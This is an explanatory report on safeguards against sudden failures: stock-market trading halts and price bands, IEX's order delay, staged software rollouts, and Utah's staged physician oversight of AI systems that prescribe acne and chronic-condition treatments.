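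Gerig and Murphy concluded that a rush of trading and a withdrawal of orders both drove the extreme prices. This is compatible with the missing-price explanation, since traders who cannot value a fund have good reason to withdraw. But Gerig and Murphy did not measure how much of each fund's portfolio had stopped trading, so their results cannot show how much of the withdrawal was due to missing prices.

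Evidence from ordinary days supports the idea that halts spill over to other stocks. Jiang, McInish and Upson (2009), also summarised by Moise and Flaherty, found that when one stock stopped trading, related stocks became more expensive to trade and each order moved their prices more. The news behind a halt may affect related stocks anyway, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to the halt. Still, one would expect some spillover when traders lose a price they rely on.

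### Erroneous trades and unnecessary pauses

When the SEC approved the bands, it expected them to reduce the number of pauses and erroneous trades, which are trades at prices so far out of line that exchanges cancel them. Moise and Flaherty, who worked on the SEC's staff, compared periods under successive rules.

| Period | Rule in force | Pauses a day, Tier 1 | Pauses a day, Tier 2 | Cancelled trades, Tier 1 | Cancelled trades, Tier 2 |
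|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–May 2010, without 6 May | None | – | – | 0.0017% | 0.0029% |
| Dec 2012–Apr 2013 | Single-stock circuit breaker | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.0011% | 0.0018% |
| Jun–Aug 2013 | Bands on Tier 1 only | 0.16 | – | 0.0008% | 0.0011% |
| May–Aug 2014 | Bands on both tiers | 0.21 | 29.19 | 0.0011% | 0.0015% |

Pauses in large stocks fell by about half. In smaller stocks they rose about sixtyfold, from one every other day to 29 a day.

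Moise and Flaherty concluded that the bands had not reduced erroneous trades. Cancelled trades in Tier 1 stocks fell when the bands arrived in the summer of 2013, but they also fell in Tier 2 stocks, which had no bands yet, so something else was probably responsible. Once the bands covered both tiers, the average number of cancelled trades was higher than under the old breaker, although as a share of all trades it was level for Tier 1 and slightly lower for Tier 2.

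The exchanges reached a different conclusion in their own assessment because they counted all the cancelled trades in one stock on one day as a single event, while Moise and Flaherty counted every trade. One bad order can produce hundreds of trades, so counting events gives a better idea of how often something goes wrong, while counting trades gives a better idea of the extent of the problem. Both measures are imperfect because exchanges cancel trades for other reasons too. In a 2026 filing with the SEC, the exchanges maintained that the bands had reduced the harm from sudden price moves and erroneous trades.

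The price bands let some erroneous trades through by design. For Tier 1 shares above $50 and Tier 2 shares above $25, the band was wider than the price deviation at which exchanges could cancel a trade as erroneous, so a trade could be inside the band and still qualify for cancellation.

The 15-second limit state mostly worked as its designers intended, with more than 90% of limit states ending within five seconds. When a pause did follow, it seldom marked a lasting change in value. In Tier 1, prices returned to roughly their earlier level within a minute of reopening after 87% of the pauses in 2014. The pause may have given buyers time to arrive, or they may have arrived anyway, perhaps 30 seconds later, and the pause only delayed trading. Deciding between these explanations would require data on comparable stocks that did not pause.

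The rule itself caused some of the pauses. At that time the bands halved in width at 9:45, 15 minutes after the open, which left some quotes that had been acceptable a moment earlier outside the band. The five minutes after 9:45 make up 1.2% of the trading day but contained 36% of all Tier 2 pauses.

### What regulators changed

The reference price at the open also caused needless pauses. Many small stocks do not trade in the opening auction, so the rule used the midpoint between their best bid and best offer, which can be far apart early in the morning. A share that closed at $40 might open with a bid of $30 and an offer of $80, giving a reference price of $55. Tier 2 stocks then had a 20% band at the open, which would have put the floor at $44 and blocked a sensible trade at $40.

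In April 2016 the SEC approved using the previous day's closing price as the reference price for stocks that open without a trade. This is usually a better guide than the earlier method, but a worse one on a morning like 24 August 2015, when the whole market opened about 5% lower and Friday's closing prices were out of date. An amendment approved in January 2017 changed how stocks reopen after a pause. For example, if a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening a stock, the next reference price is now the edge of the band that the stock hit, so the new band starts from where trading stopped.

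The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the bands permanent and ended the double width at the open. This removed the sudden narrowing at 9:45, but it also tightened the bands in the most volatile part of the day. In Gerig and Murphy's sample, 78% of the funds that paused on 24 August first paused while the bands were still double. Under the present rule, the same price moves would have hit the limit sooner.

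There were about 12,300 limit states a day in the summer of 2014. The LULD Plan Operating Committee reported 389 a day in 2025. The new reference price at the open probably accounts for part of the drop, although Moise and Flaherty doubted that bad opening prices explained all the excess in small stocks. Pauses rose from about 29 a day in 2014 to 43 in 2025. Brief touches of the band are now much rarer, and about one limit state in nine leads to a pause, compared with roughly one in 400 in 2014.

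The committee counted 10,763 pauses in 2025, 22.5% more than in 2024, and saw no need to adjust the bands. Its members are the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, and its report compares each year with the one before. This comparison can reveal a sudden malfunction, but it can't show whether the market would be better or worse without the rule.

### Faulty bands in June 2024

The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA) oversees one of the data feeds that carry the bands to every exchange. On 3 June 2024, it had a problem with the bands from 9:30 until 10:27 a.m. In a statement quoted by The Stack (2024), the CTA said a new software release might have caused it. The CTA recovered by switching to a second data centre that was still running the old version.

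The Lewiston Tribune (2024) reported that incorrect price bands might have affected 40 securities, including Chipotle and Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares. Several large companies appeared to have lost 99% of their value in seconds. Fortune (2024) reported that the NYSE cancelled every Berkshire trade at or below $603,718.30. Exchanges had also cancelled trades after the 2010 flash crash.

Not everyone accepted that faulty bands fully explained the incident. Markets Media (2024) reproduced an objection from the trader Joe Saluzzi, who argued that even with the wrong limits in place, a sale at a tiny fraction of the normal price should first have used up all the better bids. A missing or misplaced band allows a trade at an absurd price, but some other fault or order has to cause it. The incident does show that a protection shared by all exchanges can fail on all of them at once.

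### Bands for overnight trading

Price bands work differently in overnight trading, which US exchanges scheduled to start at 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) fixes the bands for the whole session, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. To allow for news that arrives after the close, the bands use two reference prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The floor is 20% below the lower price, and the ceiling is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $40 and rises to $44 by 7:45 p.m. on good results, it can trade overnight between $32 and $52.80.

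Trading does not pause automatically when a stock reaches a band. The listing exchange can halt the stock, but the halt lasts for the rest of the night so that trading resumes when more buyers and sellers are present. This avoids what happened in August 2015, when a stock reopened into an almost empty market and promptly stopped again. Overnight markets will be thin. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that overnight trading through brokerages and banks made up 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026. The exchanges call the fixed bands a first phase and plan to propose revised ones once they have data.

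## The 350-microsecond order delay at IEX

The delay at IEX applies to every incoming order, unlike halts and price bands, which take effect only when prices move too far. It deals with a problem that occurs when a price has changed on one exchange and traders have not yet updated their offers on another, which lasts less than a thousandth of a second each time.

### Stale quotes and the race to trade on them

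A market maker is a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. It posts these quotes on many exchanges at once. When the price moves on one exchange, the market maker's quotes on the others are stale, or out of date, until its new instructions arrive. *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a US appeals court opinion, gives the travel time between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey as 185 to 341 microseconds.

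A faster trader can use that interval to buy at the old price and resell at the new one. This practice, called latency arbitrage, is a race between the trader who wants the stale quote and the market maker who wants to withdraw it. Zhu's Carnegie Mellon dissertation, *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*, summarises a study of such races on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race a minute. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about 20% of trading volume. Three firms accounted for more than half of the wins and losses.

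Market makers pass on their losses by quoting worse prices or smaller quantities. One firm told the SEC that it spent at least $10 million a year just to lose fewer stale quotes. But Aldrich and Friedman (2017), in *Order protection through delayed messaging*, review earlier research and report that estimates of fast trading's net effect are often positive, although it can raise costs for ordinary investors.

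### How the delay changes who acts first

IEX's protection relies on pegged orders, which the exchange reprices as the best prices across all exchanges change. Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00, the best offer is $10.02, and an investor has a buy order pegged to the midpoint, $10.01. If the best bid then falls to $9.98 and the best offer to $10.00, the investor's order should move to $9.99. A fast trader who reaches the order before IEX reprices it can sell to the investor at $10.01 and buy the same shares elsewhere for $10.00, with almost no risk.

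Suppose also that the trader's order takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX and news of the price change takes 250, because it travels by a slower route.

| Microseconds after the price falls elsewhere | Without the coil | With the coil |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The trader's order reaches IEX and trades at $10.01 | The trader's order enters the coil |
| 250 | IEX receives the new prices, too late | IEX receives the new prices and moves the investor's order to $9.99 |
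| 550 | – | The trader's order leaves the coil and finds no bid at $10.01 |

IEX wins the race if

time for IEX to get the news and reprice < trader's travel time + 350 microseconds

Without the coil, IEX is 50 microseconds too late. With it, IEX has 300 microseconds to spare.

The coil offers protection because IEX exempts its incoming price data and its own repricing from the delay. A uniform delay wouldn't help because, as Aldrich and Friedman point out, it doesn't change the sequence in which fast and slow messages arrive. If a market maker sends a cancellation 30 microseconds after a fast trader sends an order, and both go through the coil, the cancellation still arrives 30 microseconds after the order.

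IEX also tries to reprice before the news arrives. A published formula uses other exchanges' quotes to detect a "crumbling quote", a best price that is probably about to change. While the signal is on, IEX stops certain pegged orders from trading at the more generous prices otherwise allowed. IEX's records suggest that fast traders aim for these moments. According to Rosenbaum, 24% of trading on IEX occurred in the 0.007% of the day when the signal was on, less than two seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour session.

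A human reaction takes about a quarter of a second, roughly 700 times as long as the delay, so no person could take part in this race. The coil also doesn't reduce the amount of trading. If a faulty program sends 10,000 orders in a second, all 10,000 come out in a second, each 350 microseconds late. The coil would not have usefully protected Knight Capital in 2012.

IEX's delay therefore works by giving exempt messages a head start, so its effect depends on which messages are exempt and whether the delay is long enough for them to arrive first. A delay meant for human review, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows before a deletion becomes final, has to be long enough for somebody to notice a problem and act.

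### Trading costs after IEX became an exchange

IEX began in 2013 as a private trading venue and became a stock exchange in 2016. It moved stocks to the new exchange in alphabetical order, which gave researchers a natural experiment, since alphabetical order should have little to do with how a company's shares trade. Hu (2019), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, compared changes in stocks that had moved with changes in stocks that had not yet moved. Trading costs fell on average, and fell more for stocks that had already traded heavily on IEX. Adverse selection, the losses from trading with someone better informed, also declined.

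Price discovery, the process by which prices absorb information, improved on average. But in stocks with heavy IEX trading, successive price changes became more closely related, which can mean that prices take longer to adjust to news.

Zhu examined the same phase-in and found lower trading costs, better price discovery and less sniping of stale quotes, both on IEX and across the market. The improvements were larger for more volatile stocks and for trading on exchanges closer to IEX, as one would expect if the delay mattered. However, Zhu's theoretical model had predicted that a speed bump would improve price discovery but raise trading costs.

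Both studies measure what happened when IEX, which had delayed orders since 2013, became an exchange in 2016, so neither isolates the effect of the delay. Once IEX was an exchange, other exchanges could no longer ignore its displayed prices when they were the best available. Hu finds some evidence that this change of status contributed to the improvement, so the speed bump may explain only part of it.

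The fastest traders send data between cities by microwave, which storms can disrupt. Shkilko and Sokolov, whose work Zhu summarises, found that adverse selection and trading costs fell when storms took away these traders' speed advantage. No exchange had changed its rules or status, so this is better evidence that the advantage itself is costly to others.

NYSE American, a smaller exchange owned by the NYSE's parent company, copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and also repriced hidden pegged orders without delay. Zhu found no significant change in trading costs or price discovery, on NYSE American or elsewhere. The length of the delay and the exemption were the same on both exchanges, so they cannot explain the different outcome.

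Zhu points instead to location and to NYSE American's designated market makers, firms formally required to support trading in particular stocks. The two exchanges' computers are in different places, so the same 350 microseconds gives each a different head start over orders from the rest of the market. IEX had warned that its design might not work at NYSE American for this reason. Most of the benefit that did occur went to the designated market makers. These explanations are plausible, but in 2017 IEX had just changed its legal status and NYSE American had not, which could account for some of the gap.

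Aldrich and Friedman built a mathematical model of a market in which investors choose between trading immediately and waiting with a pegged order, and professional firms choose between making markets and sniping stale quotes. In the model, when a delay protects pegged orders, more investors use them and fewer firms snipe. Prices stay closer to the share's underlying value and trading becomes cheaper.

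The model also predicts longer waits to trade as more investors choose pegged orders and the queue grows. Pegged orders are hidden, and exchanges fill displayed orders first when the price is the same. This mattered in practice at IEX, where pegged orders supplied nearly three-quarters of the volume from resting orders in December 2016, excluding orders that could be sent on to other exchanges. The model's predicted benefits shrink or reverse under some conditions, such as when investors are especially impatient. A study that measures only the cost of completed trades would miss the time investors spend waiting.

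### TSX Alpha's delay in Canada

On 21 September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a speed bump that made the market as a whole worse. It delayed incoming orders by a random one to three milliseconds, but traders could pay a higher fee to place and cancel certain large resting orders without delay. In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) studied fast traders' use of this exemption.

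Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 10,000 shares at $20.00, with 8,000 on offer at other exchanges and 2,000 at Alpha. Its broker's software sends orders to all the exchanges at once. The orders elsewhere trade immediately, while the order to Alpha is delayed. A fast trader with shares on offer at Alpha sees the other trades, guesses that someone is buying a large number of shares, and cancels its offer. When the delay ends, the 2,000 shares are gone, and the fund may have to pay $20.01 or more for them elsewhere.

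Chen, Foley and colleagues found that fast traders did cancel in this way. Large orders became harder to fill at Alpha. Small orders, which reveal less about where the price is going, moved there. This left traders on other exchanges with a larger share of the orders likely to move the price against them, so they quoted wider spreads. Traders at Alpha did not narrow theirs.

At the same time, Alpha began paying traders who accepted a quote and charging those who posted one. To separate the effects of the new fees and the speed bump, the researchers compared Alpha with CX-2, a Canadian exchange with nearly identical fees and no speed bump. The two exchanges performed almost the same except when orders exempt from the delay were present at Alpha. At those times, fast traders earned over a cent a share more at Alpha than at CX-2, while slower traders did worse. This is strong evidence that the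 exemption caused the harm, rather than the new fees.

IEX's delay also favours some resting orders, and Chen, Foley and colleagues question whether it should be called symmetric. But it differs from Alpha's in two ways that probably matter. First, IEX itself reprices orders by a published formula, so an investor with slow computers gets the same protection as a fast firm. Alpha's traders had to react in under a millisecond, so only the fastest could benefit. Second, IEX's delay is fixed, so a broker can send the IEX part of a large order 350 microseconds early and have all the parts arrive together. Alpha's random delay made that impossible. No study has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

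### The dispute over approval in 2015 and 2016

IEX applied to become an exchange in August 2015. The NYSE called its design "unfair, complex and opaque", according to *IEX Exchange Application* (2015) by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. IEX replied that it was responding to complexity that the NYSE and others had created to suit high-speed traders. The CFA Institute thought investors should decide the matter by choosing where to trade.

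The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC* (2016), the order that decided IEX's application, records 474 comments. Large asset managers and public pension funds mostly supported IEX, arguing that the delay would protect long-term investors from latency arbitrage. The main opponents, rival exchanges and high-speed trading firms, objected that exempting hidden orders from the delay would encourage traders to hide their orders, leaving fewer visible to the public. One critic complained that IEX had produced no data to show that speed-based trading did harm or that the delay would prevent that harm.

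Opponents won one important change. IEX had planned to exempt its own routing service, which forwards unfilled orders to other exchanges, from a delay that competing brokers would face. In February 2016 it redesigned the service to go through the same 350-microsecond delay as competing brokers' routers.

The delay raised a legal problem under the Order Protection Rule, which stops exchanges from trading at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. The rule protects only quotes that a trader can access immediately. If IEX's quotes qualified, traders who disliked the delay would still face it whenever IEX had the best price. The SEC approved the exchange on 17 June 2016 and reinterpreted "immediate" to allow a delay too short to interfere with fair and efficient access to quotes. Aldrich and Friedman give the new limit as one millisecond, nearly three times the delay at IEX.

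The SEC had approved IEX's speed bump, but in February 2020, as Zhu recounts, it rejected a plan for a four-millisecond delay at Cboe's EDGA exchange that would have exempted cancellations. It called the plan discriminatory and said Cboe had not shown it would help the market. Later that year the SEC let IEX extend its own protection to displayed orders, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2022.

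### Options and the 2026 court ruling

An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks but around 1.5 million options. When one share price changes, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of option quotes, each of which is stale until its update arrives.

On 18 September 2025, the SEC approved an IEX options exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay. IEX uses a formula based on quotes from eleven other exchanges to predict when an option's price is about to move against a market maker. When the formula signals such a move, IEX cancels or reprices the quote, whichever the market maker chose in advance. At least 200 microseconds must pass between signals for the same side of the same option.

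Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-speed trading firm, asked a court to overturn the approval. Its lawyer argued that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Citadel objected that IEX withdraws a stale quote when it would cost the market maker money but leaves it in place when it would earn a profit.

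The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. Rosenbaum accepted that the rule treats market makers differently but found that the SEC could reasonably consider this fair. Market makers must quote continuously, and other investors benefit if protecting market makers leads to better prices. Citadel also argued that other exchanges could not compete with such a design. The court answered that IEX had only about 3% of the stock market after years of operating one.

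Citadel had a better argument when it asked what share of orders the rule would affect. IEX had estimated that its formula would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second, though for some options the figure could reach 0.2%, or about 47 seconds. The question was reasonable because IEX's own stock-market figures show how much trading can fit into a tiny part of the day. The court replied that ordinary investors don't time their orders to the microsecond, and that Citadel had no evidence that those investors' orders would cluster at the affected moments.

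The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* says the court deferred to the SEC on whether latency arbitrage was a problem in options and whether the delay would solve it. The judges had to decide only whether the SEC's conclusions were reasonable, and there was no trading data to examine because the options exchange had not yet opened. The exchange opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house that settles its trades, so IEX can now count the orders its formula affects.

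## Canary deployments and staged rollouts

Software companies deliberately create a comparison group each time they stage a release, because the users who don't yet have the change show what would have happened without it. Researchers got a similar group by luck when IEX moved stocks to its new exchange in alphabetical order. A market-wide halt is harder to judge than a staged rollout because it leaves no stock trading normally.

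Companies stage releases because changes can cause failures. Google reports that most of its incidents begin when engineers release new software or new settings. Engineers test changes beforehand, but test systems never quite match the real one, and some faults appear only when real users arrive.

### A release from start to finish

For example, engineers at a shopping website who have rewritten the program that looks up prices would first choose a canary group, usually at random. The load balancer, which shares incoming requests among the servers, would then send 5% to servers running the new version. The remaining 95% would go to the old version and serve as the control.

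The monitoring system has to record errors separately for each version. In Google's example, the faulty version raises the failure rate for the whole service to only 1%, which an engineer could mistake for ordinary noise. When the errors are split by version, the faulty version has a 20% failure rate and the other has almost none.

It also matters that both versions run at the same time, because people use a service differently at different hours and on different days. If engineers replaced the whole system on a Monday and compared its behaviour before and after, they would be comparing a weekend with a working day.

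After a set time, engineers or an automated system widen the release or reverse it. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central service at Google that automatically analyses key measurements during a change. Some companies keep two complete copies of a system running, which takes twice as many machines, so that they can quickly reverse a release by redirecting traffic to the old copy.

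The damage from a faulty release depends on how long it runs as well as how many people receive it:

failed requests = requests per minute × share on the new version × failure rate × minutes until reversal

If the website handles 10,000 requests a minute and the release is reversed after 30 minutes, sending the faulty version to everyone causes 60,000 failures, compared with 3,000 if it goes to 5% of traffic. The 30 minutes include detection latency and response latency, and Google assumes both are about the same with or without a canary.

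That assumption favours canaries, because a small group produces evidence more slowly. It makes little difference for a fault this severe, since the canary still produces 100 failures a minute. But if the fault broke only one request in 10,000, the canary would produce one failure every 20 minutes, and the fault could take hours to distinguish from background errors.

### Choosing the size and the wait

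Google bases the size of a canary on an error budget, the amount of failure a service can have before it misses its reliability target. For example, a service might have a target of answering 99.9% of requests successfully and normally achieve 99.95%, which leaves a budget of 0.05%. A canary that received 0.05% of traffic could fail every request indefinitely without breaking the target, but one that received 5% would use up a 30-day budget in about seven hours.

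A tiny canary is safe but may reveal little. A canary needs enough traffic, and enough variety in it, to resemble the full service. It should also run during busy hours, because slowdowns often appear only under heavy load. For long jobs such as video encoding, the canary must last at least as long as one job.

How long a canary can run depends on how often a company releases software. A team that releases once a week can watch a canary for days, but a team that releases 20 times a day has little more than an hour for each. Running several canaries at once saves time, but Google advises against it because one change can distort the measurements for another. Engineers may also blame a canary for errors that happened before it began if, for example, they judge a 30-minute canary by the number of errors in the past hour.

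Using several stages eases the conflict between safety and information. The first group is small, and engineers check it only for obvious trouble such as crashes and failed requests. Later groups are large enough to reveal subtler problems, such as a growing backlog of work. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measurements. Each needs a definition of acceptable behaviour, and if the definitions are too strict, repeated false alarms will lead operators to ignore the canary or turn it off.

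Some rollouts expand on a fixed schedule. Apple's App Store, for example, lets developers release an update in stages over seven days. This limits how many people have the update on the first day, but it works as a safeguard only if somebody looks for faults during the week and stops the release when they find one.

### Sizing stages to stay within a loss budget

Many companies set the size of each stage by rough guidelines. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives a way to calculate it. Before the release, the company sets a loss budget, which is the most it is willing to lose over the whole rollout, and a risk tolerance, which is the probability it will accept of losing more than that. The loss can be in money or anything else the company measures for each user.

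The loss from a release is the difference between what users did with the new version and what the same users would have done with the old one. Nobody can observe the second part, so the algorithm estimates it from the control group. After each stage it updates its estimate of the average effect per user and its uncertainty about that estimate. It then picks the largest next group that keeps the probability of overspending within that stage's share of the risk tolerance. With ten stages and a total tolerance of 5%, an equal share is

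1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/10) ≈ 0.51%

The full calculation allows for differences between individual users and for uncertainty about losses in earlier stages. Leaving those out gives a simpler version that shows how the algorithm behaves:

largest next group ≈ remaining budget / (2.57 × uncertainty − expected gain per user)

The 2.57 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 0.51% of a bell curve in one tail. Suppose a company has $10,000 left in its budget and expects the new version to make no difference, with an uncertainty of $1 per user. It can include about 3,900 users in the next stage. If the results from those users reduce the uncertainty to 20 cents and the budget is still $10,000, the following stage can include about 19,500. So the rollout speeds up as evidence accumulates, even if the evidence shows no benefit.

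If the new version looks clearly beneficial, the budget no longer limits the rollout, and the algorithm gives the new version to half the users but no more, because an even split allows the most precise comparison. If the estimated losses have used up the budget, the algorithm sets the size of the next group to zero, acting as a circuit breaker triggered by estimated loss.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on 5,000 simulated rollouts for each kind of data. For four kinds of data, losses exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of runs, below the 5% tolerance. The algorithm was therefore more cautious than the company required, which reduces losses but also delays good changes.

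In a fifth test, the new version became more harmful at every stage, and the algorithm no longer kept the risk within the limit because it had sized each group using evidence from earlier, milder stages. This is the method's main weakness. An engineer who widens a release because the last stage went well is also assuming that the next stage will be no more harmful.

The opposite case was a feature that started out harmful and improved during the rollout, as it might if engineers fixed it. A small budget and a low tolerance could stall such a feature before it reached half the users. Holding back part of the budget for later stages helped it reach half the users sooner.

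The researchers also used statistics from a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, where Mao worked, though for privacy reasons they had to simulate the individual users. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen the stages without a specific budget, and their schedule roughly matched the algorithm's when the algorithm held back part of its budget. This suggests the algorithm's pace is realistic, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would have prevented more harm than the data scientists did.

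### What companies report

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). This is easier to estimate than the number of panics a trading halt has prevented, because a canary that stops a bad release leaves a record of the fault. It is harder to know how long the fault would have lasted if everybody had received the release, since engineers notice some faults within minutes.

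The other three-quarters of incidents show that many failures either have nothing to do with a release or get past the canary.

CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for food delivery, puts more than 80% of its service releases through a canary. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen connect this to the growing amount of code written by AI. They had not yet seen code quality fall, which they credited to careful human inspection, but they expected companies to want lighter ways of stopping bad code if the trend continued. Careful inspection takes longer with every added line, whereas a canary takes about the same time however large the release is. But a canary can only catch faults that affect something it measures, so it can miss problems that a reviewer would object to in code that works today.

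### Faults that staging misses

A fault can take longer to appear than a rollout stage lasts. Some programs fail to release memory after using it, so the server gradually runs out. If that takes five days and each stage lasts one, the new version can pass through four stages and reach every user before the first server crashes. Longer stages would catch the fault, but they would also delay every harmless release, including security fixes.

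Other faults appear only at full scale. Imagine that the new price program asks the database three questions for each request, where the old one asked one. The load on the database, relative to normal, is then

load = (1 − share) × 1 + share × 3 = 1 + 2 × share

At a 5% share the load is 1.1 times normal, and at 25% it is 1.5 times normal. If the database can handle 1.8 times its normal load, both stages look healthy, but the database fails at 50%, when the load reaches twice normal.

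Comparing the new version with the control group may not help at that point, because both versions use the same database and both stop working. Google warns about this and recommends checking the service against fixed targets as well as against the control. The algorithm that Li and colleagues propose has the same weakness, since it assumes that one user's results do not depend on which version other users have. That is often untrue of marketplaces and messaging services, where users interact.

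An unrepresentative first group can hide a fault that would be obvious among other users. For instance, a company that first tries new software on its own employees learns how it runs on fairly new computers with fast connections. Choosing the group at random from all users avoids this bias, but a small random group may still include nobody with an old printer that makes the program crash.

Reversing a release does not always reverse its effects. Google's error-budget calculation covers failed requests, which users can usually repeat, and explicitly excludes harms such as a data leak. When harm can't be undone, the size of the first group matters more than the speed of reversal. If a faulty version exposes customers' addresses, a 5% canary means that far fewer customers are affected, but returning to the old version doesn't make those addresses private again.

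One way to reduce that risk is to send the new version a copy of real requests and discard its answers. Engineers can see what it would have done while the old version continues to answer users. But this works poorly when the two versions share stored data, because handling the copy can change the data the old version reads. It is also dangerous if the new version can act on the outside world. For example, a billing program that receives copied orders might charge customers twice.

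Staged rollouts don't protect against changes that bypass them. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but this update was a file of threat-detection settings, which it sent to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attacks. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many computers could not start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Because the crashes were immediate and obvious, even a small canary with a wait of a few minutes would probably have caught the fault. CrowdStrike later promised to stage these updates too.

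### Utah's AI-issued acne prescriptions

Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatments to adults in Utah under a one-year pilot. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription within about 15 minutes. The pilot is structured like a staged software release, but the stages differ mainly in how closely physicians check the system. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

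| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Three | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | – |

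To move to the next stage of the pilot, Nolla has to meet preset safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs written approval from the state.

Stage one can show how often physicians accept the system's prescriptions. With 95 agreements in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The figure may also make the system look better than it is, because a physician might approve a reasonable prescription they wouldn't have chosen themselves. In a stricter test, the physicians would pick a treatment before seeing the system's choice. Using two physicians also provides a useful measure of how often they disagree with each other. If they disagree in one case in ten, a 95% target for the AI is hard to interpret.

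This stage can provide little evidence about how patients would fare without the physicians, who stop bad prescriptions before anyone uses them. The requirement of no serious adverse events is also easy to meet, because the system prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, which should rarely cause such events whoever prescribes them. Even if the system prescribed other treatments, seeing no serious events in 100 patients would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

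Stage two provides the first evidence of how the system performs when it acts alone. Physicians still review every case, so they should find most prescribing errors within about a week. The patient may have started treatment by then, but an acne cream usually leaves time to correct the mistake. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients also complete weekly check-ins, which could show whether the treatment works and whether it irritates the skin. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that this stage would cover about the next 500 patients, so it may end closer to the 600th patient than the 500th.

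The eight-week minimum is short for judging results, since acne treatments often take two or three months to take full effect. A patient who joins in the seventh week will have used the cream for less than two weeks when the stage could end. The slow memory fault poses the same problem. The state could address this by waiting until the last patients in stage two have finished a full course.

The published stages also lack a control group. Acne comes and goes, and people tend to seek treatment when it is bad, so many patients would improve somewhat anyway. Studies of trading halts have the same problem, because they start measuring when the market is at its worst. Nolla could compare its patients with similar people who saw a dermatologist or were still waiting for an appointment. Without that comparison, the pilot can show whether the system prescribes much as physicians would, but not whether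 patients do better or worse with it.

By stage three the checks are much thinner. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them are seriously wrong, the probability that a 10% sample misses all ten is about

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

The sample would make a general decline easy to spot. If the error rate rose to 10%, about ten of the 100 sampled prescriptions would be wrong. But the decline might have lasted a month before anyone reviewed the sample. Nolla's rule that physicians also review every case with a side effect should help find individual errors, if the patient notices something. A patient whose rash the system has mistaken for acne may just conclude that the cream doesn't work.

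Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to Fadul. A test that large reveals far more about common errors than 100 patients can. The live stages are meant to find problems that the tests could not, such as people taking poor photographs or leaving out part of their medical history.

The quality of the evidence also depends on who collects it. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and any outcomes it has observed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also allows the company to share de-identified data with state-vetted outside auditors. The agreement bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm that the system's output causes, so the company has a financial reason to be careful even when nobody is checking. The agreement runs for 12 months and the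 first two stages take at least 12 weeks, so stage three can last about 40 weeks at most unless the state extends the agreement.

Utah has set stricter targets in another pilot, meant to ease a shortage of mental health providers. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians check the first 250 requests beforehand and must agree with the system in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a target above 99%, and then take monthly random samples. The first target allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases, while Nolla is allowed five in 100. Raising the target as supervision loosens makes sense, because later errors reach patients before a physician sees them.

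Utah's earliest pilot of this kind, run by Doctronic since January 2026, lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% at random after that. Counting each class separately slows the rollout, but it is a sensible precaution because a system that handles blood-pressure tablets well may still make mistakes with diabetes drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians in the first five months, when they were still checking its work. However, the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic.

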